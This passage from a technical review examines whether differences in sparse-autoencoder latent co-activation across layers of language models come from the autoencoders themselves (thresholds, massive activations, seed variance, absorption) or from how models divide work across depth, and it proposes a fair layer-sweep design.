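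The researchers repeated the ablations at all four layers of the story model. Removing the dominant latent had a large effect at every layer, and the penalty increased that effect. But accuracy with every latent in place fell from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 1 matches the original model and 0 matches removing all the latents. An ablation has little performance left to remove when the reconstruction starts at 0.13, so these results cannot show whether interactions weaken with depth. The measure also covers only the MLP blocks, not attention.

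### Joint effects that do not add up

An ordinary autoencoder can represent a joint effect only by giving it a latent of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of latents to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\,C_2\,(Uz)^{2} + \lambda_3\,C_3\,(Uz)^{3} .$$

Here $z$ is the list of latent activations, $Az$ is the usual sum of decoder directions, and $U$ combines the latents into a much smaller set of numbers, which the model squares and cubes one by one. Suppose "star" and "coffee" each contribute 1 to the same number in this set. Squaring their contributions separately gives a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, but squaring their sum gives $2^2 = 4$. The extra 2 comes from the combination and could help represent "Starbucks".

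Koromilas and colleagues trained these autoencoders on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers that used the latents to identify properties of the text improved by an average of about 8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while reconstruction error stayed about the same. The products also include squares, such as "star" times itself, so a single latent's contribution can change nonlinearly with its own strength even when "coffee" is absent. Some of the improvement could therefore come from these squares rather than from interactions between different latents.

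The learned pair weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents fired together, which is evidence that pairs with a strong joint term need not be pairs that often occur together. For an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance between latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts, which is unsurprising because covariance largely measures co-firing. Koromilas and colleagues also used the learned interaction directions to steer the model's output towards the combined meaning, which suggests that later layers can use these directions.

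The products describe how latents combine within one layer's activation, not how they affect latents at the next layer. A high weight on "star" and "coffee" would therefore not show which earlier computation combined them.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) used a related method at one layer, layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents, then trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the active latents. The second network has a linear part and a part that multiplies pairs of latents. Together they reduced the error by 23%, but the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction.

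Training everything together worked better, with 41% less reconstruction error than an ordinary autoencoder. It also brought the model's predictions closer to the original when Claflin replaced the activations with the reconstruction. The linear part alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, the pairwise part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the pairwise part to the linear part gained only one percentage point, so most of the improvement came from a better linear reconstruction rather than from joint effects.

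Claflin then looked for a joint effect on the model's output. He trained another autoencoder on the second network's internal activity and, from its 7,500 latents, selected one that responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion. He set this latent to several fixed values and measured the scores of four groups of words, such as formal and unemotional ("therefore") or casual and emotional ("totally"). The change for each group was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect ($p = 0.027$).

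This evidence is modest and covers only one hand-picked latent. The four groups consist of output words, so the test shows that the latent affects vocabulary unevenly, not that two input latents have a joint effect. Ablating the formality and emotion latents separately and then together would measure a joint effect directly, and repeating this at several layers would show whether it changes with depth.

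## How much of the difference comes from the autoencoder and not the model?

The autoencoder alone can create differences between layers as large as many that researchers have reported, and it can also hide real ones. Several of its effects make the middle layers look unusual, which is a problem because most claims about depth concern those layers. None of the co-activation studies measures how much of its result comes from the autoencoder, but one can often work out in which direction a particular problem would bias a trend.

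### Thresholds and the size of activations

Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and the activations of latents grow with them unless the researcher rescales the data. More of them therefore exceed a fixed firing threshold in later layers. Suppose every latent's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution, so that weak activations are common and strong ones rare. If their average rises from 1 at an early layer to 4 at a later one, the share above a threshold of 1 rises from 37% to 78%. Latents would seem to fire about twice as often at the later layer, although only the scale had changed. This would raise the Jaccard similarity of unrelated pairs and lower the PMI of related ones, so co-activation could seem stronger or weaker depending on the measure.

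Li and colleagues counted a latent as active when its activation exceeded 1. This rule would distort a comparison across layers, but all their lobes come from a single layer, so their results avoid that problem.

Balcells and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of each latent's maximum activation, which removes the problem of scale because multiplying every activation by 4 also multiplies the threshold by 4. However, a single extreme activation can raise the threshold sharply. Among 10,000 activations from the exponential distribution, the largest is typically about 10 times the average, so the threshold is about twice the average and about 14% of activations pass. If one token activates the latent at 100 times the average, the threshold rises to 20 times the average and almost nothing else passes. Latents would then seem to activate much less often at layers where such extreme tokens occur.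 A high percentile of the latent's non-zero activations would be a safer reference point than the maximum.

### One direction that dominates the middle layers

Extreme tokens occur mostly at particular depths. In many language models, early MLP blocks write huge values into a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Researchers call these values massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

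*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much of the variance at each layer of Pythia-160M lies along a single direction, the first principal component. The share rose from 5% in the embeddings to 93% at layer 3, stayed above 90% until layer 7, and fell to 45% at layer 10 before rising to 64% at the last layer. In three copies of the model with random weights, it stayed at about 4 to 5% throughout. The model therefore learned this trend, but autoencoders turn it into several misleading trends.

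An autoencoder could represent the dominant direction $v$ with one latent. It could also use two latents whose directions lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. When both latents are equally active, the parts along $u$ cancel and only $v$ remains. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on the strength of activations, so both solutions are equally good, and another training run can settle on a different $u$. Delisle and Tan call latents of this kind tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each dictionary, about 1% of the latents in use, and almost none recurred when they trained the autoencoder again.

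Ablating one tile breaks the cancellation between the two latents. If the activation along $v$ has size $a$, the squared error left along $u$ is $a^2\tan^2\theta/4$, which at an angle of 80 degrees is eight times the squared size of the original activation. The model's predictions can get much worse even though the ablated latent has no meaning of its own. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage. In a layer-by-layer ablation study, a few latents in the middle of a model could therefore look extremely important because of the autoencoder rather than the model's computation. The effect was weakest in the two Gemma 2 models, so ablation results from Gemma are less affected.

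Tiles should also distort co-activation, although Delisle and Tan did not measure this. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along the dominant direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 62 tiles fired almost exclusively on the token that marks the start of a text. If all 62 fire there every time, their 1,891 pairs would each have a Jaccard similarity close to 1. The co-activation graph would then contain a tight group unrelated to the subject of the text, and the layer would look more modular than it is. Clarke and colleagues may have encountered this problem in Gemma 2 2B, where they had to exclude the start token because of co-activation on it.

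The dominant direction also affects the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the usual measure of an autoencoder's accuracy. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so if it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance,

$$\text{FVU} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the error on everything else. An autoencoder that misses 20% of the rest would have an FVU of 19% on the embeddings of Pythia-160M and 1.4% at layer 5.

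Delisle and Tan calculated both errors for public autoencoders at three depths. The dictionaries below have about 16,000 latents, or 32,000 for Llama:

| Model | Layers | L0 | Ordinary FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6, 12, 22 | 76, 82, 72 | 19%, 21%, 25% | 20%, 26%, 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 21, 35 | 114, 127, 122 | 23%, 18%, 25% | 24%, 28%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7, 13, 22 | 58, 61, 62 | 6%, 12%, 20% | 13%, 27%, 27% |
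| Llama-3.1-8B | 6, 16, 27 | 31, 32, 29 | 40%, 37%, 42% | 41%, 38%, 44% |

In Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder's ordinary error is lowest at the middle layer, but its corrected error is highest there, even with slightly more active latents. In Gemma 3 1B, the ordinary error keeps rising towards the end, while the corrected error levels off after the middle. The correction hardly changes Llama's figures, and its middle layer is still the easiest of the three layers to reconstruct. Comparisons of Gemma Scope 2's autoencoders at equal L0 should therefore use the corrected error, and one model's pattern should not be generalized to the others.

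Dropping the first token from the analysis solves the problem in some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more general remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction. An L1 penalty also helps, because tiles that lean away from $v$ need larger activations to contribute the same amount along $v$. Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small use this penalty, so studies based on them are probably less affected by tiles.

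### Another seed, another dictionary

The random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared only 30% of their latents. L1 autoencoders were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

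Training an autoencoder again with a different seed can give similar overall results but different latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed at layers 2, 6 and 10, but this check covered whole autoencoders, not individual latents.

For a layer sweep, the important question is whether some depths are less reproducible than others. Delisle and Tan trained two autoencoders at each of three layers of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, and counted a latent as shared if the other dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

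| Layer | Variance along the dominant direction | All latents shared | Top 50 by ablation shared | Top 50 shared after removing that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 30% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93% | 63% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 | 11% | 65% | 96% | 92% |

At layer 3, 70% of latents have no counterpart in a second dictionary for the same layer, while layers 12 and 23 have almost equal rates. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, its later autoencoders are no less reproducible than its middle ones, so separate training would not explain why turnover rises in the later layers. The evidence is limited to two seeds at three layers, though, and the autoencoders for GPT-2 small are of a different type. In further tests at other layers of several models, 6% to 71% of all latents recurred, compared with 47% to 66% at the middle layers, so reproducibility probably depends strongly on depth in some models.

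*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares latents across seeds, models and layers. It finds that unstable latents, those that fail to recur between training runs, mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect on reconstruction or prediction. Their directions differ between runs but lie within much the same lower-dimensional subspaces, so these latents are not necessarily noise. Measures based on those subspaces should therefore vary less between seeds than a graph of individual latents. Surface patterns may be more common in early layers, which would fit the low rate at layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B.

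Their finding that stable latents account for most of the dictionary's effect is largely consistent with the 8% in the table once one separates out the tiles, which are few but often fill the top of the ablation ranking. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and reproducibility.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared their latents one to one with those from a run on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of latents matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million, 29% matched, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. Good reconstruction at every layer therefore doesn't show that the latents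 at every layer would stay the same with more data. The experiment covers only one layer per model, so it can't show whether some depths need more data than others.

Random variation between seeds produces peaks that are equally likely to fall at any depth. If a researcher trains one autoencoder per layer on an 18-layer model with no trend across depth, the layer with the highest value will typically be almost two standard deviations above the average.

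### Features that split, merge or absorb one another

In the toy model in *Broken Latents*, the latent for a broad feature stayed off whenever a narrower feature was present. This is an example of absorption, which training for sparsity encourages. If an autoencoder has separate latents for "Paris" and the broader feature "city", both must be active on the word "Paris". But only one needs to be active if the "Paris" latent's decoder direction includes the "city" direction.

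Absorption erases co-activation between a specific feature and a general one that always accompanies it. If "city" is present on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and "Paris" on 100 of those, the two features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.10 and a phi of 0.30. After complete absorption, the "city" latent fires only on the other 900 tokens and never with "Paris". Jaccard falls to 0 and phi to −0.03, so the features would appear slightly negatively correlated. Absorption could explain some of the pairs that Clarke and colleagues found firing together less often than chance predicts, but so could real mutual exclusion between features. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not systematically reduce absorption.

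In splitting, several latents each cover part of one feature. If two features each occur on 1,000 tokens and occur together on 500, their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. If the first splits into two latents that divide its tokens evenly, each latent fires on 500 tokens and occurs with the second feature on 250. Each latent's Jaccard similarity with the second feature is then 0.20, while the PMI stays at 2.3 bits.

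Splitting and absorption could bias a depth trend in opposite directions. When dictionary size is fixed, splitting is probably more common at layers with fewer features, because more latents are left over. If early layers have fewer features, splitting would lower their Jaccard co-activation scores and make the middle layers look more connected by comparison. Absorption would make the middle layers look less connected if they contain more broad categories alongside their specific members. No layer sweep has measured both, so the net effect is unknown.

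### When features occur together too often

Two features can also merge into a single latent. If they always appear together in the same proportion, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, and no method could tell them apart using the activations alone. A co-activation graph would then show the model's most closely linked pair of features as a single node.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions under which this kind of ambiguity does not arise. They treat each activation as an exact sum of feature directions with non-negative strengths. They then assume that each activation contains no more than a small, fixed number of features, that features are not negligibly weak when present, and that different features have nearly perpendicular directions. Their last assumption limits co-occurrence. With $n$ features in total, $n_i$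 tokens containing feature $i$ and $n_{ij}$ containing both $i$ and $j$, it requires

$$\max_{i \neq j}\; \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i} \;\ll\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Under these assumptions, the data determine the feature directions almost exactly, apart from their order, their scale and possible splitting. The proof constructs a linear transformation that approximately recovers the directions from the activations. This works because features that rarely overlap leave distinct patterns across the tokens.

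The limit is very strict for a language model. With 16,000 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.8%. A feature present on 1% of tokens would exceed it with every unrelated feature by chance, and the pairs that co-activation studies look for exceed it many times over. In a real model, the number of active features is also far from small or fixed.

Recovery may still be possible when the condition is broken, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues did find a matching decline when they trained autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions and at most three features per activation. Recovery fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. They used random directions and their own training method, so the same limit need not apply to TopK or L1 autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on real models do find latents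 that fire together much more often, such as those for the days of the week and their hub in GPT-2 small.

The result suggests that sparse autoencoders recover features less reliably the more those features co-occur. They would then miss the most co-activation in the layer where it is strongest, so a real peak in the middle of a model would look flatter than it is.

### Equal settings, unequal dictionaries

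Even if every layer's autoencoder has the same L0 and dictionary size, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy can still differ between layers. The number of working latents may also differ, because some latents die during training, meaning they rarely or never fire again.

The dominant direction seems to contribute to this. At the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where it holds nearly all the variance, Delisle and Tan counted 5,098 of 14,336 latents as alive. When they removed that direction before training, the number rose to 7,638. In Gemma 2 2B, where the direction is weaker, the number rose only from 7,501 to 8,047 out of 9,216. A layer with a strong dominant direction may therefore have a much smaller working dictionary. Since clusters grow as dictionaries shrink, this could make clusters in the middle layers look larger.

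The number of active latents (L0) also changes the number of tiles. In GPT-2, autoencoders with an L0 of 32, 64 and 128 had medians of 35, 65 and about 70 tiles, while doubling the dictionary size made almost no difference. If one layer's autoencoder has an L0 of 32 and another's has 64, that difference alone could make the false group on massive-activation tokens nearly twice as large in the second layer.

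### Models with random weights

A comparison with shuffled firings can't separate structure the model learned from structure that was there before training. A transformer with random weights still carries information about its input tokens, so autoencoders trained on it can find latents for particular words. Those latents will fire in the same passages whenever the words appear together.

The usual interpretability scores don't help separate the autoencoder's contribution from the model's. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from a random model can score much like those from a trained one. Convincing descriptions of a layer's latents are therefore not enough to show that the layer has learned structure.

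Some patterns across layers disappear in untrained models, while others remain. The rise and fall of the dominant direction in Pythia-160M disappears in untrained copies, as does the peak in intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in other models. But in an untrained OLMo, the communities of residual-stream coordinates still matched what the layers do more closely than random groups did. The studies of latent co-activation have no random-weight baseline, so it is unknown whether the trends in lobes, clusters and modules would also appear in untrained models.

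### A fair layer sweep

A fair sweep across layers would use the same text for models that differ in their massive activations, such as Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers would exclude first positions and special tokens, then subtract the dominant direction separately at every layer.

Researchers would train autoencoders at four levels of sparsity, with five seeds per level, to estimate the L0 at which each layer leaves, say, 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. They would compare the layers at that level of unexplained variance and then again at a fixed L0, because layers that need different numbers of active latents to reach the same unexplained variance cannot match on both measures. They would also adjust the dictionary sizes until each layer had a similar number of live latents. Judging by the results of Ghosh and colleagues, each run should use well over 50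 million tokens.

This comes to 240 autoencoders for Pythia-160M and 520 for Gemma 2 2B. A smaller version would train autoencoders with five seeds at one early, one middle and one late layer, and use the spread between seeds to judge single runs at other layers.

A latent would count as active when its activation exceeds 20% of the 99th percentile of its own non-zero activations. This threshold would adjust to each latent's scale without depending on one extreme token. The researchers would recheck the result with every non-zero activation counted as active, and compare latents only with others that fire about equally often.

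Researchers would need two baselines for each layer: shuffled firings, and a copy of the model with random weights on which they repeat the whole procedure, including training the autoencoders. To estimate how much co-activation the autoencoders hide, they could also add pairs of artificial features to the activations before training, with known co-occurrence rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and measure how much of that co-occurrence the latents reproduce at each layer.

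The autoencoder would no longer be the most likely explanation if modularity, measured relative to both baselines, were then higher in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The difference would have to be larger than the spread between seeds and appear in at least two model families.

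## What in the model could explain the differences?

A difference that remained after those checks would have to come from how the model divides its work between layers. Researchers have proposed three main accounts of that division. The layers may fall into stages with different jobs, each layer may slightly improve one running prediction, or the first half of the model may do most of the new computation. Nobody proposed these accounts to explain co-activation, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on whole layers, so one has to infer what each account implies for latents.

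### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that a model works in four stages. Early layers combine the tokens of a word or name into one representation. The next layers, up to about the midpoint, build more abstract features from the context. Later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last few layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing candidates and features that are no longer useful.

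One study tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer made accuracy collapse, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions after the same swap. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of their operations can probably run in either order.

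These experiments show that the first layer is different, but they show no boundary among the middle layers, where the model can do without any one layer. The last layer is sensitive in only some models. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

The evidence for a boundary near the midpoint comes from other measurements, some of which also cover Microsoft's Phi models. In the first half of the model, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. Neurons that promote particular next tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. After that, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once.

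The most precise later test was of word assembly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to trace the process in Llama 2 7B to two steps within layer 1. They found a similar two-step process in twelve models from eight families. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position inside the attention blocks, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

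GPT-2 small learns a vector for each position, while Gemma 2 2B uses rotary embeddings. If both follow this pattern, word assembly takes up at least five of GPT-2 small's 12 layers but at most five of Gemma's 26. Comparing the first third of each model could therefore mean comparing different stages.

### Gradual refinement

On the gradual-refinement account, each layer slightly corrects the model's current prediction. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that deleting any layer except the first barely worsened the model's predictions. Earlier researchers had found the same robustness in image networks with residual connections, which supports the idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations.

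Lad and colleagues use similar robustness to layer deletion as evidence for stages. A model might still work without a middle layer because all its layers make similar corrections, or because several layers within one stage share a function. Deleting single layers cannot distinguish these possibilities.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) contrasts refining a prediction along a smooth path with "compositional assembly", in which layers build increasingly abstract features out of earlier ones. If a model works by refinement, adding layers should divide the same path into smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They trained linear maps to predict the activations at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at each layer of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched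 best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But two models that passed through the same stages would also match best at the same relative depth.

It is also unclear whether the running prediction improves smoothly. The logit lens results suggest that it barely improves in the first half of the model, but the logit lens is unreliable in early layers because it decodes every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers favour common tokens and that later layers heavily revise these guesses. This fits a running prediction, but not one that each layer improves only slightly.

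The depth at which a prediction settles also depends on the token. The same study found that models use early layers to predict function words, such as "the", and later layers for content words and recalled facts. If each prediction settled abruptly, but at layer 8 for some tokens, layer 14 for others, and so on across many layers, the average over all tokens would still improve smoothly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that individual predictions are refined gradually.

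### Uneven use of depth

Csordás and colleagues' main claim is that models make poor use of the second half of their layers. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They measured the ratio of the size of each layer's contribution to the size of the residual stream at that point. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half, fell sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

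Some of the decline occurs because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers. The ratio would then fall by 29% between layers 20 and 40, and by another 29% between layers 40 and 80. This decline is too gradual to explain a sharp drop in the middle layers.

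They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $\ell$ changed:

$$\frac{\left\|(h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell)-(\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\right\|}{\left\|h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\right\|} ,$$

where $h$ is the normal stream and $\bar h$ is the stream after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer adds exactly what it would have added anyway. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later contributions much less than skipping one in the first half. When the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens in a text, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

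The second half of the model still matters for the current token's prediction, since skipping a layer there changed that prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these later layers refine the current prediction mostly independently of one another. Their conclusion is close to the second half of the stages account, and both place a change near the midpoint. They differ mainly on whether deeper layers build new results from earlier results.

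Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the use of later layers as mathematics problems got harder or factual questions required more steps, using 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, but it calls for better-validated measures.

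Training may account for some of these differences. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia models finetuned with few constraints on a relational reasoning task used more layers to integrate information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier problems. When the finetuning preserved their general language ability, they did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems. The small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics also used more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

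### What latents mean at each depth

The clearest evidence from autoencoders is about which text activates latents and which tokens they promote. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent explain 250 Gemma Scope latents, 50 from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The agent described the text that activates each latent, the tokens that become more likely when the researchers amplify it, and the relation between the two. It could then improve its descriptions over up to ten rounds.

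To test a description of a latent's inputs, a model wrote prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. The output score measures how well a description covers the tokens the latent promotes, with a penalty for including tokens it suppresses.

| Layer | Near misses that left the latent inactive, first attempt | Output score, first attempt | Output score, after refinement | Latents that passed every test, after refinement |
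|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 6 | 79% | 0.31 | 0.71 | 74% |
| 12 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.66 | 74% |
| 18 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 78% |
| 24 | 74% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 90% |

Before refinement, latents at layer 0 were the easiest to explain by their inputs, and those at layer 24 were the easiest to explain by their outputs. This pattern would fit a shift from representing the input to preparing the output. After refinement, the output scores were nearly equal across layers, so the early latents' low output scores had come largely from poor first descriptions. The relation between a latent's inputs and outputs was still clearest at layer 24, with an average score of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 at the other layers.

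The middle layers had the lowest pass rates, but with 50 latents per layer, the gap between 74% and 84% could easily be due to chance. Output effects should also be clearer at layer 24 under any explanation, because only one layer follows it.

The examples fit the stages account somewhat better. Liu and colleagues found that layer 0 latents often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while many at layer 18 respond to meaning. At layer 12, a latent that responds to tourism promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. But these descriptions come from informal inspection of five layers, so they cannot show whether the change happens in steps.

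### A shared workspace in the middle

More direct evidence for boundaries comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. Adding a token's direction to the stream makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and

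$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at token $t'$. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens returned mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, which the researchers call the workspace, it returned abstract concepts that persisted over many tokens. In the last few layers, it returned the next token. The similarities between lens directions also changed in three blocks, although the researchers note that some models change more gradually and that sampling only 25 depths makes the changes look sharper than they are.

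About 25 lens directions were active at once in the workspace, compared with almost none in the first third. This resembles the rise in active features expected under the stages account. But the total number of active features could follow a different pattern, because these directions explained less than 10% of the variance in the activations and few autoencoder latents aligned with them.

The lens also provides weak evidence about co-activation. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at a time. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. After a change of category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens. Latents that behaved this way would form tight co-firing groups. But the researchers pooled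 the workspace layers and did not run the same test on the early and late layers, so the results do not show that such groups are tighter in the middle layers.

The early boundary could be an artefact if the lens cannot read early layers. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in different proportions and measured where the resulting activation lay between those of the unblended countries. In early layers, its position followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a threshold. This is good evidence that processing changes around that depth, at least for country names in Claude.

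The workspace extends far into the second half of the model's layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama's layers has little effect on later tokens. The conflict is smaller because the attention heads that carry the workspace's concepts between tokens are mostly in the first half of the workspace, at about 38 to 65% of the model's depth. But when the researchers asked Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Csordás and colleagues found no evidence of this step-by-step use of depth, though this is one example in a different model.

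### Can latents tell the accounts apart?

The accounts have different implications for a layer sweep, although the stages account leaves the direction of any change in modularity open:

| Account | Active latents | Co-firing groups | Modularity | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Few at first, more in the middle | Word forms, then topics, then likely next tokens | Changes near the boundaries, in either direction | The measures change at unrelated depths in similar models |
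| Gradual refinement | Smooth change, if any | Slow drift from layer to layer | Smooth change, if any | An abrupt change between neighbouring layers, larger than the spread between seeds |
| Uneven use | Most change in the first half | Much the same groups throughout the second half | Little change in the second half, except at the very end | Ablating second-half latents at one token strongly changes latents at later tokens |

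The available data are not enough to decide between the stages and refinement accounts. In GPT-2 small, the clusters at layer 0 concern spelling and those at layer 8 concern context. This fits the stages account, but comparing only two layers cannot show whether the change is abrupt or gradual. Fernando and Guitchounts found that groups of residual-stream coordinates changed smoothly across layers in three open models, which favours refinement. In Claude, however, the lens directions changed in blocks.

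The evidence on uneven use is also mixed. Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B seem to form fewer new features in their later layers, as that account implies, but GPT-2 small's latents turn over most in its later layers. The extra dense latents in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B could mark a final stage, but Csordás and colleagues also treat the last few layers as an exception. The mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension spans many layers and fits either stages or refinement.

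Higher modularity in the middle layers would not rule out gradual refinement either, because refinement could produce a smooth rise and fall. How abruptly modularity changes with depth would be more informative than how high it peaks. A sweep should also measure co-activation separately for different kinds of token, such as the first and last pieces of words, function words and recalled facts. If the groups of co-activating features changed abruptly for each kind, but at different depths, gradual refinement would be wrong even if the average over all tokens changed smoothly.
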